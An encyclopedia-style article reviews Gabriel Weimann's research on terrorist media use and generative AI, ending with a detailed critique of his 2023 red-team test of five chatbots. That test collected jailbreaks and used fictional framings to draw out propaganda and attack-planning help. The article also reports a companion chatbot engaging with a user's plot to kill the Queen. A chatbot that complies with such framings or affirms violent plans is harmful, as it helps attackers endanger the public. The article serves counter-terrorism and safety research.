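# Gabriel Weimann on terrorist use of generative AI

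## Weimann's career and theory of terrorism as communication

Gabriel Weimann is an Israeli communication scholar who has studied how terrorists use the media since the 1980s, first newspapers and television, then the internet. In recent years he has warned that terrorists will exploit generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video from patterns learned in existing data. He is professor emeritus of communication at the University of Haifa and a full professor at Reichman University in Herzliya, where he heads the Media and Terrorism Desk at the International Institute for Counter-Terrorism (ICT). The *Journal of Information Warfare*'s page on him lists nine books and 250 papers. His main books on terrorism are *The Theater of Terror* (1994), written with Conrad Winn, *Terror on the Internet* (2006) and *Terrorism in Cyberspace* (2015).

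Weimann studies media effects, or how coverage changes what audiences think and do. The courses listed on his University of Haifa staff page include public opinion, television and international propaganda, and his publications include work on Israeli election campaigns and gender in television commercials. He approaches generative AI from this background rather than from computer science, so he mostly asks how a group could use a new tool to affect an audience, and seldom how the tool works.

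### The theater of terror

The comparison with theater predates Weimann's work. The terrorism analyst Brian Jenkins wrote in 1975 that terrorists aim at the people watching, and that the victims are incidental. Weimann and Winn turned the idea into a book-length empirical study, using the RAND Corporation's records of international attacks between 1968 and 1986.

In their account, an attack works in four steps. First, a group plans the attack around how it will look. Tsfati and Weimann (2002) compare this planning to staging a play, with a script, cast, sets and props. Taking hostages heightens the drama, though the hostages may mean nothing to their captors. Second, editors and broadcasters decide whether the attack is news and how much space or airtime to give it. Third, their coverage carries it to people far from the scene, including frightened citizens, possible sympathizers and foreigners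 who had never heard of the cause. Finally, those audiences change what they talk about, what they think of the group or what they demand of their government, and the group watches the reaction.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. In the RAND records for 1968 to 1980, Weimann found a significant rise in attacks on Western victims, mostly by non-Western perpetrators. He read this as a bid for Western media attention, but it could also reflect whom those groups were angry with. To study editors' choices, *The Newsworthiness of International Terrorism* compared the same records with coverage by three American television networks and nine newspapers, testing which features of an attack predicted whether it made the news and how prominently. Coverage does not necessarily help the group that gets it. *Transnational Terrorism and the Western Elite Press*, a content analysis of 158 incidents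 in *The New York Times* and *The Times* of London between 1968 and 1974, found plenty of coverage, but it seemed to undermine the terrorists' effectiveness.

Weimann used experiments to test how media coverage of terrorism affects audiences. In a study published in 1983, he compared people's views of terrorists before and after they read press coverage, and concluded that the coverage improved the terrorists' image. *'Redefinition of image'* applied an experimental design to press and television reports of two terrorist events, because earlier researchers had mostly measured the amount of coverage rather than public opinion. David Miller criticised the 1983 study in *Gabriel Weimann on Terrorism and the Media*, a passage from a 1994 book on propaganda and Northern Ireland. Weimann's respondents held very similar views, and most of them objected to terrorism both before and after the experiment.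 Miller asked why, if media coverage is so good for terrorists, these people thought so badly of them in the first place.

Both men could be right. A strongly hostile reader can become slightly less hostile, and a before-and-after comparison will detect the change. But groups do not recruit from the hostile majority, and an experiment on like-minded opponents of terrorism cannot show whether coverage wins over the few people who might join.

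### From the press to the internet

The internet mattered to this theory because terrorist groups could publish on their own websites without going through editors. In *How Modern Terrorism Uses the Internet*, a report for the federally funded United States Institute of Peace (USIP), Weimann (2004) wrote that traditional media have "selection thresholds" that terrorists often cannot get past.

Tsfati and Weimann searched for the websites of organizations on the US State Department's terrorism list and found that almost all of the groups avoided describing their own violence. Instead, the groups complained about censorship and publicized political prisoners, themes that appeal to audiences in democracies. Hamas and Hizbollah were the exceptions, and Hizbollah kept a running count of its operations and of the dead on both sides.

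The 2004 report lists eight uses of the internet, which can be sorted into two kinds. Communicative uses, such as psychological warfare, propaganda and recruitment, aim to influence an audience. Instrumental uses help a group operate, and include gathering information on targets, raising money, keeping scattered cells in touch, sharing training manuals and planning attacks. Recruitment fits both kinds because it persuades people and also brings the group new members, and Weimann classes it as instrumental in his own summary.

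The distinction matters because the theater of terror covers only the communicative kind. One of the report's cases is David Copeland, who planted nail bombs in London in 1999, killing three people and injuring 139. He said at his trial that he had learned his methods from manuals he downloaded. A theory of staged violence gives no particular reason to expect attackers to use the internet as a source of instructions, or to expect that a better source would produce more attackers like him.

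Weimann's most quoted evidence for the growth of terrorism online is a count of websites. In its announcement of *Terror on the Internet*, the United States Institute of Peace said the number had risen from 12 in 1998 to more than 4,800 in 2006. Weimann's 2014 slides, *When New Terrorism Met the New Media*, extended the count to more than 9,800 sites, a collection he also used for *Terrorism in Cyberspace*. The figures look less consistent when compared with the studies they came from.

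| Date | Sites | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | 16, from 14 groups | Tsfati and Weimann |
| 1998 | 12 | United States Institute of Peace; Weimann's slides |
| January 2002 | 29, from 18 groups | Tsfati and Weimann |
| 2003 | 2,650 | Weimann's slides |
| 2003–4 | "hundreds" | Weimann's 2004 report |
| 2006 | more than 4,800 | United States Institute of Peace |
| January 2014 | more than 9,800 | Weimann's slides |

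The slides cite the 2002 article for the figure of 12 and the 2004 report for 2,650, but the article gives 16 and the report gives only "hundreds". The 1998 search covered sites in English, and the 2002 search added Arabic. Much of the jump from 29 to 2,650 in about a year probably came from a wider definition, since the later scans included supporters' sites as well as the groups' own. Terrorist sites also often disappear and return at a new address, so an archive that Weimann had kept for sixteen years may well contain some of them several times. The number of sites certainly grew a lot, but these figures are not comparable enough to calculate a growth rate.

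By 2014 the groups were moving again, this time from websites to social media. Weimann (2014), in *New Terrorism and New Media*, wrote that they were leaving their old websites because intelligence agencies and activists had been monitoring and attacking them. Social media also attracted the groups because it was free and reliable, their intended audience was already there, and they could approach individuals instead of waiting for visitors. They could also tailor messages to a narrow segment of the public, a practice marketers call narrowcasting.

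Weimann's example of al-Shabaab's attack on the Westgate mall in Nairobi in September 2013 fits the theater of terror almost perfectly. While its gunmen were still inside, the Somali group described and justified the attack on Twitter, and journalists around the world passed its statements on. His example of Arid Uka, a lone actor (someone who attacks without direction from a group), is weaker. Uka shot dead two American servicemen at Frankfurt Airport in 2011, and had watched a jihadist video on YouTube within hours of the attack. Weimann attributes Uka's whole radicalization to the internet, but Uka's browsing history can't establish what he would have done without the material he watched.

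### The 2004 report on cyberterrorism

In December 2004 Weimann published a second report for USIP, *Cyberterrorism* (Weimann 2004), on whether terrorists could cripple power grids, dams or air traffic control by hacking into them. He adopted a strict definition from the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, under which cyberterrorism is an unlawful attack on computers or networks that is meant to coerce a government or its people for political ends and is harmful enough to count as violence or at least to generate fear. He found no recorded case that met this definition and called the threat at the time exaggerated. IEEE Spectrum's *Terror Goes Online* reported his view that the threat was "greatly overstated".

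He based this view on specific cases. US troops in Afghanistan recovered al-Qaeda laptops that held an electronic model of a dam and information on water systems and nuclear plants, but the evidence suggested that their owners used the internet to coordinate physical attacks. A widely repeated story that a twelve-year-old hacker had nearly opened the floodgates of an Arizona dam was largely false. In a 2002 war game sponsored by the US Naval War College, hackers failed to crash the internet, and officials concluded that terrorists would need $200 million, a country's intelligence resources and five years of preparation to mount such an attack.

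Weimann also identified groups that gained from the fear, including technology companies seeking federal research money after the dot-com crash, security consultants, politicians, and journalists who did not separate hacking from terrorism. Still, he warned that a generation of terrorists who had grown up with computers might see more potential in cyberattacks than their elders did, and he concluded that we can neither deny the threat nor dare to ignore it. The report is therefore best read as a judgment about the threat in 2004 and a warning about its future.

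His writing on AI has a different tone. In January 2024 Weimann and five co-authors published a study of how terrorists might misuse chatbots, which opens and closes with a warning from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the technology could "go quite wrong". The page for an episode of the International Institute for Counter-Terrorism's podcast *(Un)masking the Threat*, with Weimann as guest, refers to the "alarming ways" in which terrorists are exploiting tools like ChatGPT, though this is publicity copy and should not count for much. His argument changed as well as his tone. In 2004 Weimann asked two questions taken from Denning, whether there are vulnerable targets and whether there are people with the ability and the motive to attack them. He answered yes to the first but was doubtful about the second, and his conclusion rested on that doubt. The 2024 study is almost entirely about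 the first question, because Weimann and his co-authors tested chatbots and did not study terrorists.

The difference is defensible, because attacking a dam's control system took rare expertise, whereas anyone who can write a sentence can use a chatbot. Terrorists' lack of skill protected dams in 2004, but it does little to stop them from using a chatbot, at least for a task like drafting propaganda.

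### Generative AI as the next platform

Weimann connects his earlier work to his work on generative AI through a historical pattern. Terrorists adopted websites in the late 1990s, then social media, then encrypted messaging apps such as Telegram. They also adopted the dark web, the part of the internet reached through software that hides users' identities and locations. Each time, they adopted the technology quickly while governments were slow to respond. Weimann argues that terrorists will adopt generative AI too, because it is the next widely used communication technology.

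The forecast that some terrorists will try chatbots is hard to fault, since terrorists use what everyone else uses, for the same reasons of cost and convenience. The moves Weimann documented, often made under pressure from the authorities, were toward tools that were cheap, easy to use and popular with the audience terrorists wanted to reach. This suggests that they are more likely to adopt a new tool if it has those features. In 2014 Weimann named MySpace and the virtual world Second Life alongside Facebook as places where terrorist groups were increasingly active. He then devoted sections to Facebook, Twitter, YouTube, and Instagram and Flickr, but wrote nothing more about MySpace or Second Life. Novelty alone would not have distinguished those two from the platforms he covered in detail.

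The list of platforms terrorists have adopted is a poor guide to how much harm will follow, because it leaves out failures such as cyberterrorism. Weimann's cyberterrorism report gave five reasons why hacking should appeal to terrorists: it is cheap, anonymous and remote, it offers a huge choice of targets, and it can affect enough people to win wide media coverage. His reasons for the appeal of websites, published nine months earlier, overlap heavily with these. Yet he counted hundreds of terrorist websites and no cyberterrorist attacks. The obvious difference is that wrecking a power grid was much harder than hosting a website. So the appeal of a technology does not establish that terrorists will use it for a given purpose.

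The pattern also doesn't show which groups will adopt AI, whether they will get more from it than from a search engine, or whether attacks will become more frequent or more deadly. Wells (2024) complained in *The Next Paradigm-Shattering Threat* that relatively little analysis had grounded the warnings about AI and terrorism. The word "next" can mislead if it suggests that terrorists abandon one platform for another. In Weimann's slides, forums are added to websites, and social media is added to both. The European Commission's *Back to the Future* (2022) treats extremist websites as an active part of a larger online ecosystem, more than twenty years after the first of them appeared.

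Chatbots also differ from earlier platforms such as websites and Twitter, which distribute messages. A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a generative AI system trained on text. It helps someone write a message or answers their questions, but they still need somewhere to post the result. Unless a group runs a model on its own machines, a company also controls its access to the tool. The company adds safeguards, which are the training, filters and policies that make a chatbot refuse harmful requests. This matters for the theater of terror because it restores a gatekeeper to a process that had lost its editors in the 1990s. Users try to get around the safeguards with a jailbreak, text that is meant to make the chatbot ignore them. In the summer of 2023, Weimann and his co-authors tried this on five chatbots.

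## The uses Weimann predicted and what has been observed since

Before describing their test, Weimann and his co-authors listed five ways in which extremists could use AI, with a sentence or two on each. Little of the list was new, and it is best read as a summary of what specialists already feared. It comes directly after a mention of a 2023 report by a working group of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, and the study cites several other warnings. In 2020, Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse tried extremist prompts on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and saw a serious risk of large-scale online radicalization. In 2023, Europol, the European Union's police agency, wrote about criminals using chatbots for impersonation and malicious code, and Australia's eSafety Commissioner wrote about targeted recruitment.

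The press first reported on a second study by Weimann, "Generative AI and Terrorism", in November 2024. The Jewish Press (2024) said it would appear in *AI in Society*, from Oxford University Press. The newspaper describes the volume as Weimann's own book, but the volume is probably the publisher's multi-author collection of that name. Ynet's *Terrorists exploit AI for propaganda and operations* lists the study's four main risks, two of which were not in the earlier list.

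| Use | What AI is supposed to add | List |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | Groups produce and distribute material faster, and bots amplify it | Both |
| Recruitment | A chatbot talks with possible recruits and fits the message to their interests and beliefs | Both |
| Automated attacks | Drones or other autonomous vehicles make attacks more efficient | January 2024 |
| Social media exploitation | Groups manipulate platforms to spread propaganda and win followers | January 2024 |
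| Cyberattacks | Groups become better at hacking | January 2024 |
| Disinformation | Groups produce and spread falsehoods | November 2024 |
| Operational planning | Groups use chatbots to prepare attacks | November 2024 |

Operational planning turned out to be the most important addition. The January list does not include asking a chatbot how to do something, although Weimann and his co-authors asked the chatbots they tested about tactics and attack planning.

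The second study also offered signs that terrorists were interested in generative AI. According to The Jewish Press, these included an al-Qaeda-affiliated group's announcement that it would hold AI workshops online, and an Islamic State technical guide to using generative AI securely. Neither is evidence that terrorists were using it. The announcement doesn't show that anyone attended the workshops, and the guide may show reluctance as much as enthusiasm, since BISI's *ISIS's Adoption of Generative AI Tools* describes what appears to be the same document as expressing deep concern about the data that AI companies collect. Better evidence of use appeared in 2025 and 2026.

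### Propaganda and social media

Weimann correctly predicted that extremists would use AI to make propaganda. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a think tank in The Hague that is separate from Weimann's institute in Israel, reviewed the research in October 2026. Its paper, *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), found that jihadists and far-right accelerationists, who want to hasten society's collapse through violence, both widely use AI to produce and spread propaganda. Moustafa Ayad of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British research organization, told DW that jihadists' output ranges from memes and TikTok dance videos to propaganda that crosses borders. In 2025 an Islamic State outlet, *Voice of Khorasan*, published its own guidance on using AI.

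Weimann's predictions about social media exploitation and propaganda are hard to separate, since both concern getting a message in front of people. Ayad's examples show people using AI to help make content. They don't show bots amplifying that content, and bot amplification was the part of the forecast that would have changed how propaganda spreads.

It is much less clear whether the new material wins anyone over. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), security researchers at Coventry University, accept that AI makes propaganda faster and cheaper to produce. They doubt that more propaganda will produce many more terrorists, because everyone else has the same tools, including governments that campaign against extremism, and people's attention does not grow with the supply of things to read. A group that relies on AI may also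 lose credibility if supporters regard its material as inauthentic. This is a particular problem for jihadists, whose authority rests on religious texts.

The point about attention applies best to a group that posts more in a language it already uses, but translation can give a group readers who could not previously understand it. Glazzard and colleagues list automated translation among the things terrorists already do with language models, but they don't treat it separately when they discuss effects.

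### Help with planning attacks

The evidence for operational planning comes from police investigations and interviews. ICCT identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI, and analysed twelve violent plots in which the plotters got support from chatbots. In late August 2026, Montreal police arrested a teenager over an alleged plan to attack a school. They say the suspect may have used AI to plan it, but have released few details.

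At least one plot ended in a deadly attack. Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that tracks terrorists' use of technology, found that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the November 2025 explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi (McElroy, 2026, *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*).

The plots that ICCT found seem to be a small share of the total. Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026) counts 45 terrorist attacks in ten EU countries in 2025 alone, along with 486 arrests for terrorism-related offences. ICCT's and Europol's counts cover different places and different kinds of event, so they can't be combined into a percentage. Known plots involving chatbots also seem to be growing in number, and Broekaert and Webber (2025) describe a surge in the title of their paper, *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*. Some growth was almost inevitable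 as chatbots became an everyday tool, and investigators who have learned to look for chat records will find more of them.

Court files can be very good evidence of what someone asked a chatbot and what it answered, but they are much weaker evidence of uplift, the help a model gives beyond what a person could readily find in public sources. To measure uplift, an investigator would have to know what the suspect would have done with a search engine and a little more time. Experts told DW that a would-be terrorist can find bomb-making information fairly easily without AI. Court files also leave out people the police never caught and anyone who gave up after a chatbot refused to help.

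Interviews with former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, go further because the members describe their organization's routine. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members and published the results in July 2026. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. The members came from the movement's two main rival factions, only one of which is aligned with the Islamic State.

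According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, both factions set up specialist AI units behind the front line. These units managed paid accounts on several platforms and asked the chatbots questions for commanders. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves, so they passed their questions up and received answers back. Interviewees said the factions used AI to identify captured equipment, repair weapons, improve explosives and review attacks afterwards. One former fighter described losing 60 men from a force of 200, and said AI had helped the group learn to send smaller forces.

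Former members of the Islamic State-aligned faction described repeated visits by foreign instructors between 2023 and 2025, including one session for roughly 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. A former commander quoted by Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, placed one workshop in 2023 or 2024 and said he first saw OpenAI's logo there. If those dates are right, instructors may have been teaching fighters to use chatbots in the same year that Weimann and his co-authors ran their test. Weimann's second study mentioned planned workshops, and these accounts broadly support it, though the training that Boko Haram's members described took place in person and in camps.

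The former fighters who gave these accounts may have exaggerated or misremembered when something happened. Since only a few people had access to the tools, some may have been repeating what commanders told them. But members of two rival factions gave similar accounts, which would be hard to explain if they had made them up. It is less certain whether Boko Haram's bombs and tactics improved because of the chatbots, the foreigners who came to teach, or more practice. HSToday notes that Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities or claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

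### Efficiency or new capability

Stéphane Baele, who studies extremists' use of AI, describes two opposed diagnoses of the problem, one alarming and one less so, in a 2026 handbook chapter, *Generative Artificial Intelligence*. David Wells, a former British intelligence official, gave an early version of the less alarmed view in a 2024 report that separated uses that improve on what terrorists can already do from uses that would give them something new. Glazzard and colleagues developed the fullest version of this argument two years later.

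They start from the idea of an affordance, which is anything a tool lets a particular user do, whether or not its designer intended it. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA discovered that a cheap Swiss timer, sold to remind motorists about parking meters, worked reliably in bombs. They take this as typical, because terrorists rarely work at the frontier of knowledge and mostly innovate by finding new uses for ordinary things.

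They then assess what generative AI can do, how easily terrorists can get it, and what effect it has. On capability, they find that a language model can gather information about a target more quickly, but from sources that were already online. It may also make errors, which is a serious flaw for this purpose. For chemical, biological or radiological weapons, they argue that making and using the weapon still takes a great deal of skill. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in such weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s and has yet to show a serious operational capability. They conclude that AI offers terrorists efficiency but little new capability. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published in July 2026, similarly forecasts that AI will probably reinforce trends such as lone-actor violence and digital propaganda rather than create new forms of terrorism.

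The Coventry article was published in May 2026, two months before the Boko Haram study, and parts of it now look out of date. A note in it cites the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer's observation that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI, because they had no operational need for it. Former Boko Haram members, however, described using it constantly for operations. The article also points to low internet access in countries with severe terrorist threats, such as Chad, where 13 percent of people were online in 2025. But one connected unit can serve a whole faction, so national figures may be a poor guide to whether a well-organized group can get access to a chatbot.

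The authors called research and reconnaissance curiously under-researched, citing a systematic review that found 28 studies of AI and terrorism. Only one of those studies dealt with how easier access to information benefits terrorists, and then only in passing. Weimann's first list also neglected this use.

Their main conclusion is harder to refute, because everything that Boko Haram's former members described is conventional, and armed groups were building bombs and reviewing failed attacks long before chatbots existed. The disagreement depends largely on whether one compares the group with all earlier terrorists or with itself a year earlier. A bigger roadside bomb is not a new capability by the first comparison, but it may well be one by the second. The second comparison is more useful for predicting casualties, because a more powerful bomb can kill more people whether or not its design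 is original.

It also makes the distinction between efficiency and capability less clear. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a former fighter who told Juelich: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Avoiding a fatal experiment matters more than saving time on a leaflet because it could determine whether a group keeps its bomb-makers. If the account is accurate, what looks like a gain in efficiency would leave the group more capable a year later.

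None of this extends to mass-casualty weapons. Some interviewees were open to using them, but the study found no sign that the factions had moved beyond conventional weapons. For mass-casualty weapons, the case for restraint made by Glazzard and colleagues still fits the public evidence, but it depends on models being unable to supply the remaining skill, and models have been improving quickly.

### Automated attacks and cyberattacks

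The predictions about automated attacks and cyberattacks have the least supporting evidence. In the plots and interviews described above, AI advised people, who then carried out the violence themselves. The newer devices that attackers adopted were usually ones anyone could buy. For example, Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke write that the perpetrator of the Islamic State-inspired attack in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025 had used smart glasses for reconnaissance. This is much closer to the parking timer example than to the predicted use of autonomous vehicles.

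Little had changed on cyberattacks since Weimann's skeptical report of 2004. As of May 2026, Glazzard and colleagues knew of no destructive cyberattack that anyone could confidently attribute to a terrorist organization. Two years is a short time in which to judge a forecast, and AI might supply the skill that hacking requires. For now, the prediction is based only on what the tools can do for hackers in general.

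### Recruitment by chatbot

Weimann and his co-authors imagined a terrorist group using a chatbot to talk to possible recruits, with the chatbot learning what interested each person and adjusting its message. This would continue the narrowcasting by terrorist groups on social media that Weimann had described a decade earlier, with software replacing the human recruiter. There is very little public evidence that any group has recruited people this way.

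The best-known case is a poor match for the prediction. On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with Sarai, a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend, and a court later convicted him of treason. No terrorist group had used Sarai to recruit him. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, called this the only confirmed case of a chatbot helping someone radicalize himself toward political violence, though it noted a French case, still before the courts, that appeared similar. More cases may have come to light since. Chail's case suggests that the risk lies at least as much in commercial companion chatbots that agree with their users as in recruiting chatbots built by the Islamic State.

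*Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), from ISD, where Ayad works, focuses on this second risk. It calls for safety tests that cover long and escalating conversations. A chatbot might handle each message acceptably and still help a lonely person radicalize himself over several weeks.

Glazzard and colleagues are skeptical about both versions. They describe radicalization as a messy social process in which technology may help but is rarely the cause, and they see no account of how anyone could automate it. They also found no evidence that terrorists were using AI to microtarget propaganda, that is, to pick out susceptible people and send each a tailored message. They cite Weimann's 2024 study as one source of the fear of microtargeting. The citation only partly fits, since his list includes a chatbot that adapts to the person it is talking to but not algorithms that sort an audience into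 segments. Both ideas assume that a better-fitting message will win more recruits.

Research on media effects gives reasons to doubt that assumption. According to the old "magic bullet" theory, a message enters the mind and changes it directly. Later studies found that people ignore most of what they see, interpret the rest through what they already believe, and check it against the views of those around them. Weimann's 1983 experiment partly fits these findings, since most of his readers stayed hostile to terrorism.

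But a chatbot, unlike a broadcast, can answer objections, and someone who talks to it every night may come to treat it as one of the people around them. If radicalization depends on relationships, that is a reason to worry more about companion chatbots like Sarai and less about AI-written leaflets.

Experiments are unlikely to settle the matter. Researchers can test whether a chatbot changes someone's mind about a tax, but changing that opinion carries very little risk, while joining a terrorist group can lead to prison or death. Researchers can't ethically try to recruit their subjects into such a group, so most of the direct evidence will have to come from studying people like Chail after they have acted.

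## The 2023 test of five chatbots' safeguards

Testing whether a chatbot refuses a request is much easier than testing whether it radicalizes anyone, because researchers only have to type the request and record the answer. In *Generating Terror*, Weimann, Pack and colleagues (2024) did this 2,250 times to learn which requests get past a chatbot's safeguards and how much a jailbreak helps. Press reports mostly repeated the success rate of 50 percent. The more surprising result, that jailbreaks made almost no difference overall, got less attention.

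### How the test worked

The team ran the test over four weeks in July and August 2023. They searched forums, discussion boards and the code-sharing site GitHub for jailbreaks and collected 49. They kept the eight that were quick to find and short (25 lines or fewer), assuming that terrorists would prefer simple ones.

They then wrote prompts in five categories: polarizing or emotional content, disinformation, recruitment, tactical learning and attack planning. Each category had seven direct prompts, in which the user states the harmful aim openly, and seven indirect prompts, in which the user asks for the same help in a fictional or hypothetical frame. They lacked the resources to test all 70, so they used one direct and one indirect prompt from each category.

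The researchers entered the ten prompts on five platforms: ChatGPT in two versions (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4), Google's Bard, Nova and Perplexity. They combined each prompt with each of the eight jailbreaks and repeated every combination five times on every platform, for a total of 2,000 responses. As a control, they entered each prompt five times on each platform without a jailbreak, for another 250. They used accounts under false names and opened a new session each time, so that earlier questions would not affect the answer.

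The researchers counted a response as a success if it was responsive and relevant to the request, however general or specific. They sent the article to the companies behind the platforms more than two weeks before publication and offered to discuss it. Many of the companies Weimann wrote to did not respond, according to The Media Line's *AI Tested as a Funding Platform for Terrorist Agenda*.

### Results by platform and prompt

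The platforms gave 1,129 successful responses out of 2,250, or 50 percent. Nearly all the others were refusals or non-answers, and 56 engaged with the request without fulfilling it.

| Platform | Underlying model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | GPT-4 | 75% |
| Nova | GPT-4 | 54% |
| ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | 53% |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4 | 38% |
| Bard | Google's own | 31% |

The comparison between platforms is the most reliable part of the study. Every platform received the same prompts and jailbreaks the same number of times, and Perplexity's lead of 37 points over ChatGPT on the same model is far too large to be chance. Weimann and colleagues included Nova and Perplexity for this comparison. A company that builds on someone else's model can add its own instructions and filters, so the three companies probably set different standards. This matters because an extremist whose request one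 chatbot refuses can try a laxer one.

Perplexity stood out again in a later test by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, in which researchers posed as 13-year-olds planning violent attacks. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026) reported that Perplexity and Meta AI helped in nearly every interaction. The questions differed from those used in 2023, so the two results can't show whether Perplexity's safeguards improved or worsened.

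Direct prompts succeeded 35 percent of the time and indirect prompts 65 percent, although part of that gap comes from how the team chose the indirect prompts.

### Why jailbreaks made so little difference

With a jailbreak, 1,007 of 2,000 responses were successful, or 50.4 percent. Without one, 122 of 250 were, or 48.8 percent. The gap is about 1.5 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance if the team repeated the test, is

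√(0.504 × 0.496 / 2,000 + 0.488 × 0.512 / 250) ≈ 0.034,

or about 3.4 points. The gap is less than half its standard error, so the test provides no good evidence that jailbreaks helped overall. It doesn't rule out a modest effect either, since the usual 95 percent range runs from about 5 points of harm to 8 points of help. Most of this uncertainty comes from the small control group. The calculation also treats all the responses as independent, when five repeats of one prompt on one platform will tend to get similar answers.

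The average hides large differences between the categories.

| Category | With jailbreak | Without jailbreak | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarizing or emotional content | 88% | 80% | 87% |
| Tactical learning | 59% | 74% | 61% |
| Disinformation | 55% | 33% | 52% |
| Attack planning | 28% | 44% | 30% |
| Recruitment | 22% | 10% | 21% |

Jailbreaks seem to have helped with disinformation and recruitment, and to have backfired on tactical learning and attack planning. These gaps have standard errors of five to seven points, so most of them are probably not chance in the narrow sense. But each row rests on only two prompts, and two different prompts might have given a different pattern. (At least one figure is also slightly off, because 33 percent of the 50 control responses on disinformation would be sixteen and a half.)

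Weimann and colleagues left the explanation to future research. Jailbreaks the team could find quickly may have been just as easy for the companies to find and block. A jailbreak could also make a harmless question look suspicious. That would fit the drop in tactical learning, because the article's example from that category is about first aid for a gunshot wound.

The 50.4 percent is an average over eight jailbreaks. Someone trying to misuse a chatbot needs only the best one, so the average does not show that jailbreaks don't work. The researchers recorded which jailbreak produced each response, but they did not publish separate results for each jailbreak or for direct prompts without one. Half of the controls used a fictional or hypothetical frame, so the 49 percent does not measure how often a chatbot helped someone who openly asked for something harmful.

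### How Weimann and the press described the results

Weimann told Ynet that it was "relatively easy to bypass [chatbots'] defense mechanisms if you know how", and that he had trained eight students with no technical expertise, all of whom succeeded. He called the technique jailbreaking, but his example was a request presented as research for a novel, which the published study classifies as an indirect prompt, a separate category from jailbreaks.

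Part of Weimann's claim holds up. He said the team obtained restricted information in over 50 percent of cases by these methods, and indirect prompts did succeed 65 percent of the time. But the terms "restricted information" and "bypass" don't fit many of these cases, because the study counted relevant answers, many of them to questions that a chatbot had no strong reason to refuse. A user who gets an answer to a harmless question hasn't bypassed anything. The control results suggest a different problem from the one Weimann described. If half the prompts work without a jailbreak, a company that blocks every known jailbreak will still have most of the problem. The published article also makes this point.

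The Jerusalem Post credited jailbreak techniques with getting through the platforms' defenses and reported a 50 percent success rate, but it did not mention that the rate in the control group, which used no jailbreaks, was 49 percent. The newspaper's example was a question about how to make a bomb. Weimann has also used this example, but none of the requests described in the study is for bomb-making instructions.

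The category with the highest success rate, 87 percent, covers requests for polarizing or emotional content. The Media Line misread the score and reported that emotionally charged prompts were the best at getting past safeguards, and Miri Eisin, the managing director of Weimann's institute, explained why emotional messages might escape monitoring. The test did not compare emotional wording with neutral wording.

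In the same article, Weimann said there was now evidence that terrorist groups were using some of the platforms very well. The chatbot test could not provide such evidence, though some has appeared since.

### What the success rate measured

A success in this test could be anything from detailed instructions for recruiting terrorists to a few general remarks. Weimann and colleagues acknowledged that the answers varied widely in quality, but they counted them all equally and didn't score how harmful they were. One of the direct prompts was about scapegoating, which might also be the topic of a sociology essay. In the first-aid example, one platform's reply expressed sympathy and urged the user to get medical help. The team scored this as responsive but not relevant, so it counted as a failure to get an answer, just as a refusal to plan an attack would.

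The two highest-scoring categories were polarizing content and tactical learning, where the prompts generally lacked words such as "suicide bomber" that a filter might catch. Without those two categories, the overall success rate falls from 50 to 34 percent, so the headline figure depends partly on the choice of questions. The lower figure isn't the true rate, since some of the excluded answers may have been useful to an extremist and some of the remaining ones useless.

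The choice of indirect prompts was also biased. Before the main test, the researchers tried all 35 indirect prompts on the five platforms and discarded those that drew no response. They then chose at random from the rest and used the corresponding direct prompts, which they had not screened this way. This inflates the 65 percent for indirect prompts, the gap between indirect and direct prompts, and the overall 50 percent. The researchers don't report how many prompts they discarded, so nobody can correct for the bias.

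The test's 2,250 responses came from ten prompts, each of which the team used 225 times. This repetition gives a good estimate of how those prompts performed on the five platforms in the summer of 2023, but little evidence about the thousands of other things an extremist might ask. The figures of 87 percent for polarizing content and 21 percent for recruitment are each based on only two prompts, and the researchers suspected that the recruitment prompts did badly because they named the Islamic State. The article reports no check on whether two team members would have scored the same answer the same way.

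Weimann and colleagues called the study an initial exploration and said that their small selection of prompts, jailbreaks and platforms could not represent all chatbots or all misuse. They acknowledged that they tested only in English, though terrorism is global and safeguards may be weaker in other languages. They also warned that the results might be impossible to reproduce, because companies keep updating their models and some platforms had since gained access to the internet.

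The test's most important omission is a comparison with an ordinary web search. A chatbot that explains how disinformation campaigns work may only be repeating what is in a newspaper. The test therefore measured whether the chatbots would answer, and it can't be used to estimate how much they would help terrorists beyond what a web search already provides.

### Newer tests that measure uplift

The 2023 scores are out of date. Google has since renamed Bard, and OpenAI has replaced both of its models that were tested. AI companies run their own safety tests, but GNET notes that these concentrate on catastrophic weapons, hacking and AI systems that act against their makers' wishes, and give too little attention to terrorists' use of AI.

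In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* announced the first results of its Counter-Terrorism AI (CT-AI) Benchmark, which used almost 2,500 prompts in total, or about 90 for each of 27 models. Around a third of the responses gave usable uplift.

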